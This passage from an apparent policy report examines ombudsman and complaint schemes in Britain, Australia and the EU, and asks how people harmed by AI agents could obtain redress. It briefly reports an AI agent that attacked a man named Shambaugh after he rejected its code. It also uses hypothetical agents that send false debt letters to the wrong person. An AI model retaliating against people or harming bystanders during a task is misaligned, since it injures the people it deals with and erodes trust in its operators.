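Complaining is free. The customer complains to the firm first, and the firm normally has eight weeks to answer. If the customer is still unhappy, they have six months to go to the service, where an investigator collects evidence from both sides and proposes an outcome. Either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. If the customer accepts that decision in time, it binds the firm and a court can enforce it. A customer who rejects it can still sue.

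The ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable" in the circumstances, taking into account the law, regulators' rules, codes of practice and good industry practice at the time. A firm can therefore lose without having broken the law. This would be useful in complaints about AI agents, because an ombudsman could find it unfair to let an agent write to somebody's employer without checking a date of birth, even if no rule yet required the check.

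The Financial Ombudsman Service says it can now award up to £455,000, or £205,000 if the firm made its mistake before April 2019. Firms pay for the service through an annual levy and a fee for each case. For 2026–27, it set the compulsory levy at £86 million and the standard case fee at £680, which a firm generally pays whether it wins or loses. It also gives each firm a £2,000 allowance against case fees, so a small firm with one or two complaints pays no case fees.

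### Results and waiting times

The table uses the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) and, for the uphold rates, the Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| New complaints | 305,918 | 214,872 |
| Complaints resolved | 227,445 | 224,261 |
| Complaints waiting at the end of the year | 163,393 | 157,990 |
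| Uphold rate | 34% | 30% |
| Resolved within three months, excluding motor finance commission | 42% | 46% |
| Cost per case | £1,029 | £1,174 |

Motor finance commission is money that lenders paid car dealers for arranging loans, often without the buyer knowing. Complaints about it distort most of the figures, because court cases and a planned compensation scheme stopped the service from resolving many of them. At the end of March 2026, they made up most of the 92,956 waiting complaints that the service could not progress.

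The Financial Ombudsman Service resolved 77% of complaints within six months, excluding those about motor finance commission. Its annual report gives the previous year's figure as 72% in one place and 83% in another, so it is unclear whether performance improved. A press release by the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) reports that it closed 51% of cases within three months in April to June 2026. The uphold rate was 26%, or 30% without motor finance commission.

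The Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS) received 110,500 complaints between April and September (Professional Adviser, *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September*, 2026). It expects 273,100 in 2027/28 (Professional Adviser, *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28*, 2026).

The service spends much less on each case than the roughly £4,600 that PHSO spends on each investigation decision. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the service's figure includes cases that people withdrew or abandoned early. The service shows that a complaint body can handle hundreds of thousands of disputes a year and still offer each complainant an individual decision.

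### The reforms of 2026

In August 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) announced wider powers to dismiss complaints without deciding who is right. Since 1 October, for example, the service has been able to dismiss a complaint that a regulator or the police are already dealing with. Some respondents to its consultation worried that people would be passed between organisations, because a police investigation may never get the victim any money. The service replied that it would consider each case individually. It had used its existing powers sparingly, dismissing just over 1,000 complaints in 2024–25 while resolving more than 225,000.

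The service also plans a registration stage, in which staff would check that a complaint is ready to investigate. It has delayed the formal rules, and it planned to start pilots with fraud cases in October. It says missing information adds an average of more than three weeks to the wait for a first assessment. However, about a quarter of people in a YouGov survey said having to provide information earlier could make them less likely to pursue a complaint.

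This matters for people harmed by AI agents because the company usually has most of the information. The service says the new stage will not require more evidence than before, but people will have to provide it earlier. That is much less reassuring if staff treat "I don't know which system did this" as an incomplete form rather than an acceptable answer.

A bill now before Parliament would go further by requiring the ombudsman to find that a firm acted fairly if it followed the relevant FCA rules as the regulator intended. The bill would also bar most complaints made more than ten years after the event. Firms want decisions to be more predictable, and it seems harsh to penalise a firm that did what its regulator asked. But rules tend to arrive after a new technology, so the first change could remove the ombudsman's freedom to criticise an AI agent's behaviour before the regulator has considered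 it.

How much freedom would remain depends partly on the Consumer Duty, a broad FCA rule that requires firms to try to achieve good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm Osborne Clarke considers it unresolved how the duty and the reforms would interact. The duty mainly protects customers, so it may not help other people much.

### Australia's single scheme

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) opened in 2018, replacing two industry ombudsmen and a tribunal for pension complaints. It works much like the British service. Membership is compulsory for most financial firms that deal with consumers, and firms fund the service so that complaints are free. A decision binds the firm if the complainant accepts it. AFCA can award up to A$631,500 per claim for most complaints.

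AFCA receives more than 100,000 complaints a year from a population less than half the size of Britain's. *Complaints hit record highs as banking dominates case load* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reports that the number has reached a new peak. AFCA attributes the rise in banking and finance disputes to financial pressure on households and poor customer support (Tchetchenian, *AFCA reveals pressures behind banking and finance complaints surge*, 2026). Neither cause necessarily means that firms are making more mistakes.

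One useful difference is that the law requires AFCA to report systemic problems to regulators. If it spotted a pattern of complaints about the same AI agent, it would have to report it.

### Customers only, with exceptions

Under the FCA's rules, a complaint to the British service must arise from one of several listed relationships with the firm. Most people qualify as customers or potential customers. The rules also cover some people who never chose to deal with the firm, such as people whose financial history a credit reference agency holds and people a firm has pursued for a consumer credit debt.

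If the AI agent in the landlord example had been collecting a credit card debt for a bank, the woman could have complained to the service because the bank had tried to recover money from her, even though she owed it nothing. She cannot complain to the service about the same mistake over unpaid rent, because a tenancy is not a credit agreement and the landlord is not a financial firm.

The service's coverage depends on the firm and the activity rather than the technology. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, a post mostly about AI-written submissions, the service's chief operating officer says it still gets few complaints about firms' own use of AI (Harris, 2026). He also warns that people who get bad financial advice from an unregulated AI platform are unlikely to be able to use the service. So a customer can complain about bad advice from a bank's AI agent,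 but probably not about the same advice from a general-purpose assistant.

Australia has an exception for road accidents. If an insured driver damages the car of someone without insurance, the car's owner can, under certain conditions, complain to AFCA about the driver's insurer. AFCA can award much less in these cases than in ordinary ones. The arrangement is relevant to AI agents because the complaint is against the insurer, which is easier to find than the person at fault and more likely to have money.

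### Complaining about a stranger's bank

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks somebody into sending money from their own bank account. For example, a buyer might pay what looks like a builder's invoice into an account that the criminal controls. The victim's bank sends the money, and the receiving bank may have opened an account for a criminal or ignored signs that the account was suspicious.

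Until 2019, the victim could generally complain to the ombudsman only about the sending bank, even if the receiving bank had been careless, because the victim was not the receiving bank's customer. In 2016 the consumer group Which? made a formal complaint to the payments regulator about how poorly banks protected victims of these scams. In 2018 the FCA consulted on letting victims complain about the receiving bank too, and the rule change took effect on 31 January 2019.

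No new Act was needed, because the 2000 Act lets the rules define who may complain. The FCA added a relationship to the list, so a person who made a payment as a result of this kind of fraud can complain about how the receiving bank acted. The change covers only what banks did from that date onwards.

A victim complains to the receiving bank first and can then go to the ombudsman. The investigator looks at how the bank checked the account holder's identity, whether it should have noticed unusual payments, and how quickly it acted on the fraud report. Much of this evidence is confidential information about the account holder. The bank can give it to the ombudsman, who can rely on it without showing the victim every detail. An investigator could treat a landlord's action log the same way.

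Under the new right, victims still did not get their money back if the receiving bank had acted reasonably. A separate change in October 2024 did more to help them recover it, by requiring banks to reimburse most victims of this fraud for payments within the UK, usually up to £85,000. The receiving bank bears half the cost whether or not it was at fault.

New fraud and scam complaints then fell by 14%, from 35,416 in 2024–25 to 30,428 in 2025–26. The Financial Ombudsman Service attributes this partly to more victims being repaid without its help and partly to fewer complaints from paid representatives. The totals combine complaints about sending and receiving banks, so they do not show the effect of the 2019 change alone. Still, automatic reimbursement probably helped more people than the right to complain, because victims do not have to argue that a particular bank was careless.

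The 2019 rule covers only one kind of harm to one identifiable group, which largely answers the objection that a company should not have to answer complaints from everybody in the world. A receiving bank, for instance, does not have to answer a stranger's complaint about its mortgage rates. A rule for AI agents could be similarly narrow, for example by covering people whom an agent contacts, reports on or tries to collect money from.

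The FCA had to change only who could complain, because other rules already made such complaints practical. The victim's payment details identify the receiving bank. Money-laundering law requires the bank to know who its customer is and to keep records for five years after the relationship ends. The bank also already belonged to the ombudsman scheme. Even if lawmakers gave the woman in the landlord example the same right to complain about the software company, she might not know the company's name, and its logs might already be gone.

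### Dispute bodies for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a broader right to complain, but companies can ignore the result. Under Article 21, independent bodies certified by national regulators review online platforms' decisions about content, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Software makes many of these decisions. The person who posted the content can bring a dispute, and so can someone who reported it if the platform refused to remove it.

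The second group can include people who have nothing to do with the author. If an AI agent posts something false about a woman on a social network, she can report the post, and if the platform leaves it up, she can take the refusal to one of these bodies. This might have helped Shambaugh if he had lived in the EU and an online platform had hosted the attack on him. But the body could only have told the platform to remove the post. It could not have found out who ran the agent or ordered that person to pay him.

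Complainants pay nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's charges if it loses and normally contributes even if it wins. The body must normally decide within 90 days. Platforms must cooperate in good faith, but the decisions do not bind them.

According to the European Commission, the bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Most people who got a decision changed did so through the platforms' own complaint systems, which by the Commission's count reversed nearly 50 million decisions in about two years. The possibility of outside review may have encouraged platforms to take complaints more seriously.

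Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body and one of the busiest, reported an even higher overturn rate. By late summer 2025 it had received nearly 10,000 disputes in less than a year and issued more than 1,500 decisions, over three quarters of them against the platform. However, many of these were default decisions, in which the body finds for the user because the platform has not supplied the content, so they do not show that the platform's original decision was wrong.

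Default decisions are an easy way to make missing evidence count against the company rather than the complainant. They work less well when the body cannot enforce them, since a platform that ignored the request for evidence may ignore the decision too. Neither overturn rate shows how often platforms then restored or removed the content.

The next table compares these exceptions by how an outsider finds out which company to complain about.

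| Outsider | Company they can complain about | How they usually identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of payment fraud | Receiving bank | Payment details |
| Person with an error in their credit history | Credit reference agency | A lender names it, or they ask to see their file |
| Person pursued for someone else's credit debt | Lender or debt collector | It contacts them |
| Uninsured car owner in Australia | The other driver's insurer | Drivers exchange details |
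| Person who reported a post | Online platform | They saw the post there |

In every row, the outsider can identify the company without an investigator's help, so none of these precedents shows whether a complaint body could handle many complaints in which the company is unknown.

### Companies paying for their own judge

Critics often point out that companies fund the industry ombudsmen that judge them. In 2025–26, the British service received £72.2 million from levies and about £138 million from case fees, and eight large groups paid roughly a third of those fees.

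The service's main protections are that firms cannot leave and that its income does not depend on who wins. For a complaint brought by a professional representative, such as a claims management company, the service collects £760 whoever wins. The firm pays £680 and the representative £80 if the consumer wins, while the firm pays £500 and the representative £260 if the firm wins. The FCA also appoints the service's board and approves its budget.

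The fees create other incentives. A firm may pay £200 to settle a weak complaint because defending it would cost £680, which is good for the complainant but unfair to the firm. The service also has a financial reason to close cases quickly, because its income depends on how many it resolves. In 2025–26 it resolved about 46,000 fewer than planned and had a deficit of £53.4 million. None of this proves bias in either direction. An uphold rate of 30% could come from a fair, lenient or harsh service, depending on how strong the complaints were.

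Users can choose among Article 21 bodies, so a body that often finds for users may attract more cases and more fees from platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, started with a grant from the Meta-funded trust behind the Oversight Board. The fees could bias decisions toward users and the grant could bias them toward Meta, but the overturn rates don't show whether either does.

### Claims companies

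Professional representatives, who take a share of any compensation, brought half of all complaints to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service in 2024–25. The service upheld about 27% of their complaints, compared with 37% of those that consumers brought directly. Complainants withdrew or abandoned almost half of the 71,682 complaints about unaffordable lending, most of which came from representatives.

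The Financial Ombudsman Service began charging representatives in April 2025. The share of complaints they brought fell to 18% in 2025–26 and to 3% in April to June 2026. The share of complaints that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% to 18%, according to the service.

The planned compensation scheme also reduced complaints about motor finance commission, so the charge was not the only cause. Complaints about everything except motor finance commission and unaffordable lending rose slightly, from about 160,900 to 165,500. This is fairly good evidence that the charge did not deter ordinary complainants, who still pay nothing.

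It may have put off some people with good cases, though. Claims companies advertise and look for patterns, so they can reach people who don't know that a firm has wronged them. People harmed by AI agents face the same difficulty. A complaint body that charged representatives heavily from the start might avoid many weak complaints but lose one of the few ways hidden harm is discovered.

### Consistency and appeals

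Firms also complain that ombudsmen decide similar cases differently. Financial Planning Today reports uphold rates of 44% for investment advice and 57% for self-invested personal pensions in 2025–26. This difference is weak evidence of inconsistency, since the complaints are about different products and mistakes. A better test would give the same files to several ombudsmen who did not know each other's decisions.

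There is clearer evidence that the service can get the law wrong. In June 2026 the High Court quashed four of its decisions on overdrafts and credit cards (Norman, 2026, *FOS on the hook for millions in legal fees to Barclays*). People normally have six years to complain, but the service had argued that this period restarted every day a bank failed to fix an unfair credit agreement, which would have made the limit almost meaningless. Four decisions are very few compared with the 224,261 complaints it resolved in 2025–26, but the same reasoning could have affected many others.

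The banks had to go to court because firms have no ordinary right of appeal, whereas a complainant who dislikes a decision can reject it and sue the firm. Barclays alone spent around £830,000, and the four banks' costs, which the court ordered the service to pay, may reach £2 million. A small deployer could not afford such a challenge. The imbalance is easier to justify when the firm is a large bank than when it is a landlord with three flats.

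The Financial Ombudsman Service gives its own casework a quality score of 94%. In September 2025 it introduced decision frameworks, which take staff through a series of questions in common types of case. It says staff report working faster and more confidently, but does not say whether their decisions have become more consistent.

### Firms that cannot pay

If a firm refuses to pay, a court can enforce a binding decision against it and the FCA can also take action, but neither helps much once the firm has run out of money. When the payday lender Wonga collapsed in 2018, about 390,000 people had valid claims over loans they could not afford. They received 4.3% of what they were owed, because Britain's compensation scheme for failed financial firms did not cover those claims.

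That scheme does cover many other losses, such as those caused by bad investment advice. Australia has had a similar scheme since April 2024. If a firm in certain sectors cannot pay an AFCA award, an industry-financed fund pays up to A$150,000. Firms that behaved well object, correctly, that they are paying for those that did not. Without the fund, however, the loss would fall on the victim, who had even less control over the failed firm.

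Many deployers of AI agents will be small, and some will disappear before a complaint is over. A binding award against them would be worth little without insurance or a fund of this kind.

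## Surveys and experiments on who complains and why others do not

A binding award or a compensation fund helps only people who complain, and most do not. In a 2024 poll of people in England who had received poor NHS care, 9% made a formal complaint. AI tools have since made complaints easier to write, and several ombudsmen think this is one reason for their growing caseloads. Most surveys of complainants concern hospitals, government departments or customer service, so they are better evidence about people who know which organisation let them down than about strangers harmed by an AI agent.

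### How many people complain

YouGov polled 2,650 adults in England who had a poor experience of NHS care. According to Healthwatch South Tyneside, part of a network that represents patients, 56% took no action about it. Healthwatch England's *A pain to complain* dates the research to September–December 2024.

HSJ, a magazine about the health service, reported that the equivalent figure for formal complaints in 2014 was 39%. A fall from 39% to 9% is hard to believe, because written complaints rose to a record over the same period. Both could be true only if the number of patients with poor experiences had more than quadrupled. It seems more likely that the two polls measured different things. The Independent reported another early figure from Healthwatch England, that 21% of patients wrote a letter of complaint after poor care.

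An older PHSO survey of 4,623 people covered government departments as well as health care. About 90% thought people should complain about poor service, but only a third of those who had been unhappy with a service complained, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Only one third of people unhappy with public service complain, research finds*.

Fewer still reach an ombudsman. The NHS receives almost seven written complaints for each one that PHSO considers, so very roughly 1% of patients with a poor experience reach PHSO. The earlier complaint arithmetic, which used invented shares, implied that 3% of people who had noticed a harm and could identify who was responsible would reach an ombudsman. That figure now looks a little high.

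The table shows why people in the two surveys did not complain. The surveys offered respondents somewhat different reasons to choose from, so the columns are only loosely comparable.

| Reason | Healthwatch poll, 2024 | Older PHSO survey |
|---|---|---|
| It would not change anything | 34% | 29% |
| The organisation would not respond effectively | 33% | – |
| Nobody would think it serious enough | 30% | 6% |
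| Fear of effects on ongoing treatment | 20% | – |
| Did not know whom to contact | 19% | 7% |
| Too much hassle | – | 14% |
| Too time-consuming | – | 9% |

Pessimism is the most common reason for not complaining in both surveys, and it has some basis. HSJ reports that 56% of people who did complain about the NHS were dissatisfied with the process and the outcome. Advertising an ombudsman would help the 19% who did not know whom to contact, but would do much less for people who expect to be ignored.

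### Who stays silent

In August 2022, Yonder surveyed 2,087 people for PHSO. The poorest respondents, who earned under £14,000 a year, were less likely to complain than those who earned £41,000 to £55,000 (31% against 39%). The gap between rural and urban residents was larger (21% against 33%). People in work were more likely to complain than those without (33% against 26%). Older people were the least likely to complain, although they used the NHS most. Age may explain part of the other gaps, since many people without jobs are retired and rural areas have older populations.

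Lack of awareness is another obstacle. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales reports that 52% of people in Wales have heard of it, its highest figure yet. People who have heard of an office may still not know what it does. PHSO found that many people do not understand the word "Parliamentary" in its name, and it planned to become the Public Service Ombudsman in 2026. PHSO also says awareness and the confidence to complain vary with ethnicity and disability, but gives no figures.

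Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia built an AI portal that helps people write complaints and tested it in experiments. The NSW Ombudsman, which partly funded the work, says that many complainants benefited and that people with English as a second language improved most. Its announcement gives no effect sizes. The experiments tested the writing of complaints, so they do not show whether the portal would help more people get a remedy.

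Education may protect people less than expected. David Baele, Belgium's federal ombudsman, says highly educated people with good digital skills also get stuck in badly designed automated processes, according to The Brussels Times.

### Stuck with the chatbot

People harmed by an AI system must first realise that one was involved, which is often difficult. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in the UK for *How do people feel about AI?*, published in 2025. Of these, 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses people for welfare benefits. An even smaller share would probably know if AI had assessed their own claim.

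People who know which organisation to blame must usually complain to it first, in Belgium as in England, according to News.belgium. This rule, which screens out most complaints to PHSO, is sensible if somebody at the organisation reads the complaints, but it works badly if customers cannot get past a chatbot.

The Dutch consumer association, the Consumentenbond, polled more than 10,000 people about chatbots in 2026. Almost 90% disliked them. Of those who had used one, seven in ten got no answer to their question, and many then found it difficult or impossible to reach an employee (Hart van Nederland, *Consumenten klaar met chatbots*, 2026). The respondents belonged to the association's panel, so they may be more critical than the average customer. But the Dutch consumer regulator, the ACM, also considers customer service chatbots often inadequate (Nieuws.nl, *ACM*, 2026).

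In October 2026, 28 Belgian ombudsman services jointly warned that customers were struggling to get help from companies. Luc Tuerlinckx, the telecoms ombudsman, said callers are "regularly trapped in an endless AI loop" and never reach a person. Other customers find a phone number, call it and are told to use the web form they have just abandoned. Some then give up on their rights.

The services received nearly 10,000 more questions and complaints than the year before. This increase does not show how many people gave up, because an ombudsman hears mostly from those who persisted. The services' warning is good evidence that the problem is common across sectors, since they cover areas from energy to health insurance, but nobody has measured its size.

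To protect customers from slow organisations, an ombudsman will usually take a case after a set number of weeks without an answer. A chatbot can also undermine this safeguard if it never registers the complaint, because the customer may struggle to prove when those weeks began. A complaint body could solve this fairly easily by accepting a screenshot or a dated note.

Digital-only services exclude some people before they can reach a chatbot. The Belgian services mention people in their eighties who own a smartphone but have no banking app, so they cannot buy some things online. The European Network of Ombudsmen reports that the Flemish ombudsman found similar problems with government services in 2025, including confusing online desks and limited telephone access. Since the start of 2026, Belgian federal departments have had to offer contact by telephone, by post and at a physical counter.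 Dutch companies have had to display a phone number and an email address since 2022, but the Consumentenbond says many do not.

### Members of parliament, deadlines and fear

Anyone who wants PHSO to investigate a UK government department still needs a member of parliament (MP) to refer the complaint, though complaints about the NHS need no referral. In February 2026 an MP asked the government to abolish the requirement, and on 4 March the minister, Nick Thomas-Symonds, replied that the government had no plans to amend the 1967 Act. He argued that the rule helps backbenchers hold ministers to account, according to Parallel Parliament. It may well do so, but it also means that a person who received a false debt letter from a department's AI agent would have to tell an MP about the supposed debt before an ombudsman could look at the complaint.

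Deadlines are probably a smaller obstacle for people harmed by hidden errors, because the time limit often starts only when they discover the error. A woman who learns after two years that an AI agent reported her to a tenant-screening company could still complain in time, though the agent's log might no longer exist.

Fear mainly deters people who depend on the organisation, such as a patient who needs further treatment or a tenant who needs the landlord to renew the lease. The woman in the landlord example has less to lose because she does not depend on the landlord. Fear is one of the few barriers that may be lower for affected third parties than for customers. But an agent attacked Shambaugh after he rejected its code, so a stranger might reasonably worry about how an agent or its owner would react to a complaint.

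### Who challenges AI systems in practice

Few people challenge an AI system alone, at least in disputes that become public. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 such disputes, drawn from earlier research, news coverage and the AI Incident Database. In each, identifiable people or groups made specific demands of a company or public body.

Affected individuals took part in 26 of the 43 disputes but acted alone in only two. In one, Moffatt won compensation from Air Canada. In the other, a McDonald's customer challenged the collection of biometric data at a drive-through but achieved little or nothing. Public-interest groups, such as charities and civil liberties organisations, took part in 31 disputes. Unions, professional bodies or groups of employees took part in 14.

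Groups can connect similar cases, pay for lawyers, attract journalists and keep going for years, which a single complainant cannot do. In 2012 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Idaho's health department over a formula that set budgets for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that the state had given them no meaningful chance to challenge cuts to their budgets, and in 2017 they obtained a settlement that required a new formula and better appeals. A court found the state in contempt in 2025, and the state had still not fully complied in 2026.

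In 2020, British students protested against an algorithm that had lowered almost 40% of A-level grades, and the government went back to teachers' assessments within days. Pi and colleagues point out that the harm was immediate, the students knew whom to blame, and the government had an easy alternative. A stranger harmed by an AI agent often doesn't know whom to blame.

Organisations also resisted complaints in ways familiar to ombudsmen. Arkansas used an algorithm to cut disabled people's home care, then argued that they had to exhaust the state's own appeals before going to court. The state's supreme court disagreed. An executive at an American eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, and the charity acknowledged the problem only after evidence and public criticism had mounted.

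The campaigns helped the public more often than the individuals harmed. Organisations abandoned the disputed system or practice in 16 of the 43 cases, but individuals received compensation or got back what they had lost in only seven. Some campaigners never asked for money, so seven out of 43 is not a success rate. Still, the results suggest that campaigns are a poor substitute for a body that can award an individual a remedy.

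The sample exaggerates the role of groups, because disputes with a campaign behind them are more likely to reach the news. Some of the coding is also inconsistent. One table attributes a copyright lawsuit against Anthropic to affected individuals alone, while another adds public-interest groups. Still, the low number of people acting alone is a reason to let groups complain on others' behalf. A tenants' charity that had seen five mistaken debt letters might recognise that they all came from one agent, which none of the five recipients could do from a single letter.

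### Does a human or outside review seem fairer?

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, published in 2020 by Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, reports a large online experiment about social media moderation. It compared several kinds of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals made the automated decision seem fairer or more trustworthy, or made participants feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants challenged the decision but also objected to the use of automation, to inconsistent enforcement and sometimes to moderation as such.

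In *What's the Appeal?*, a 2022 study, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked participants to choose between review processes that differed in who conducted the review, whether the affected person could take part and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They rated human review with participation as the fairest.

The two studies are compatible, because people can prefer one kind of appeal to another and still think an unfavourable decision unfair. Yurrita and colleagues (*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 2023) separated some of these effects in an experiment in which 267 people considered an imaginary loan application. Participants thought the process fairer when applicants could contest the decision, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Being able to contest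 a decision may therefore matter more to people than human oversight.

There is less evidence on outside bodies. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision affected their judgments more than who had made it. An ombudsman should therefore expect many complainants who lose to think the process unfair, however independent it is.

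All four experiments studied people facing decisions about themselves, or observers of such decisions. None included an ombudsman or a stranger whom an AI agent had mistaken for somebody else. Such a stranger may care much less about how the review feels than about whether it gets the letter withdrawn.

### Do reviewers correct the machine or defer to it?

A human reviewer is useful only if they notice the AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, they often followed it, and accuracy fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists and about 45% for very experienced ones.

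People making real decisions do not always follow a wrong recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, so they did not have to rely on the score.

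*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants showed no sign of following an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people may still follow both algorithms and human experts too readily.

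An ombudsman's investigator is better placed than the radiologists were, because a complaint is already a warning that something may have gone wrong. The investigator can also obtain evidence the agent never had, such as the woman's date of birth. It would be sensible to look at that evidence before reading the agent's explanation, because a fluent chain of reasoning could mislead the investigator just as a wrong suggestion on a scan could mislead a radiologist.

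### When AI writes the complaint

Complaints have risen across Britain's public-sector ombudsmen. The table uses data from PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025). The offices measure complaints and waiting times differently, so changes over time are more informative than comparisons between offices.

| Ombudsman | Complaints considered, 2024–25 | Rise since 2022–23 | Average wait at the assessment stage |
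|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary and Health Service | 9,692 | 25% | 67 days |
| Local Government and Social Care | 12,611 | 25% | About 35 days |
| Housing | 7,082 | 42% | – |
| Scotland | 3,065 | 39% | 25 days |
| Wales | 3,232 | 16% | 28 days |
| Northern Ireland | 1,333 | 27% | – |

PHSO and the Scottish and Welsh offices have all noticed more AI-written complaints, but nobody has measured how much of the rise in complaints is due to AI. Pressure on public services and the offices' efforts to make themselves better known may also have contributed over the same period. *Generative complaints* found a recent upsurge at the main British complaint services and a similar one in freedom of information requests. This fits the idea that chatbots make it easier for people to assert their rights, but Rosenbaum, who wrote the paper, acknowledges that direct evidence is limited.

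AI probably had more to do with the 54% rise in complaints to the European Ombudsman in 2025, which the office partly attributes to AI tools. Inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492, according to the Law Society of Ireland. By these figures, the office received about 1,220 more complaints than in 2024 and opened about 80 more inquiries. It had opened about 18 inquiries for every 100 complaints in 2024, but added only six or seven for every 100 additional complaints. The AI tools seem to have prompted more people to complain without reliably directing them to the right office.

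The Financial Ombudsman Service estimated from a small sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments, Regulation Tomorrow reports. The figure does not cover new complaints, and it may include people who only asked a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph as well as those who let it write everything.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, is the main free route for complaints from many people harmed by a private company's agent. Davies, in *The ICO is swamped*, reports that it received more than 42,000 complaints in a year, with 55,000 expected in 2026. The office admits that it already struggles with the volume. So the woman in the landlord example may have a right to complain there but wait a long time for an answer.

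Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributes a fivefold rise in complaints at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to ordinary people using AI, citing the researcher Chris Schmitz. Chen does not say when the rise began or how anyone identified the AI-written complaints. The bureau's annual reports show about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and 3.2 million in 2024, mostly about credit reports. The credit reporting industry blames much of the growth on companies that charge people to clean up their credit records, and AI's share of it is unknown.

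### Better access, slower answers

AI can help some people complain. The Financial Ombudsman Service says AI may have made some of the responses in its sample more coherent and better structured. A chatbot might also help the woman in the landlord example with a harder task than writing, by suggesting that she ask the landlord what data he holds about her. But it cannot tell her that an AI agent made the mistake if nobody has disclosed this.

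AI-written complaints can make more work for the staff who read them. Professional representatives have sent the Financial Ombudsman Service submissions of about 200 pages, containing multiple inaccuracies, in reply to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. New Zealand's chief ombudsman, John Allen, warns in the Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) that AI can cite laws and cases that do not exist. He says some AI-written complaints lack focus and take a long time to progress.

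Complainants' false confidence about the law may cause ombudsmen more trouble than the length of their complaints. Pieter-Jan De Koning of Belgium's federal ombudsman says that AI can convince people on the basis of invented facts that the law is on their side, which makes them less willing to compromise. European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints* reports that Belgium's pensions ombudsman has seen people ask a chatbot about their pension, get a different answer from the pension service and then doubt the service. Ombudsmen settle many cases by agreement, so even a short complaint takes more work to resolve when the complainant has become certain of winning.

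Longer queues also hurt people who never used AI. PHSO told a House of Commons committee that it would probably have to investigate 16,000 cases a year, about twice as many as three years earlier. Its productivity had risen by about 20% in that time, so if both figures are right, it would need roughly two thirds more capacity to keep up. PHSO calls AI a "double-edged sword" because it also hopes digital tools will make its own work 10% more efficient.

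Only a small minority of people with a grievance complain formally, and some of the new complainants would previously have stayed silent. A rise in weak complaints therefore does not mean that ombudsmen should want fewer complaints, nor does it prove that AI has reduced the number of valid ones.

Some offices are trying to improve AI-written complaints rather than discourage them. The Flemish ombudsman offers a prompt that people can paste into ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot to get a short, neutral and factual complaint, according to Business AM's *AI-klachten overbelasten Belgische klanten- en ombudsdiensten* (2026). Myriam Parys, who heads the office, has also noticed that the demanding tone of AI-written emails often disappears when staff phone the sender. A short call early on may take less time than checking 20 pages of legal argument, and would also suit people who find writing difficult.

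Cases may be harder when a customer's AI agent deals directly with a firm's chatbot, so that no person writes anything on either side. The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked the financial regulator to clarify what records firms must keep in these cases and how people can reach a human.

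## Two Australian investigations of automated welfare decisions

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman has investigated two automated welfare systems. In 2017 it examined the debt recovery system now known as Robodebt and failed to report that the system was unlawful. In 2025 it concluded that a different system had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments, but the department responsible had stopped those cancellations more than a year earlier.

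### How averaging created false debts

Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and their payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had the total that each employer had paid a person over a year or a period of employment. In July 2016 the Department of Human Services began using software to compare the two figures, and the department asked people to go online to explain any difference. If somebody did not respond or gave incomplete information, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights of the job and calculated a debt from the result.

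An invented example shows what could go wrong. A casual worker has the same employer all year. He earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when he claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight (the real rules were more complicated). He earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

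| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he was entitled to | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit he received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment each fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

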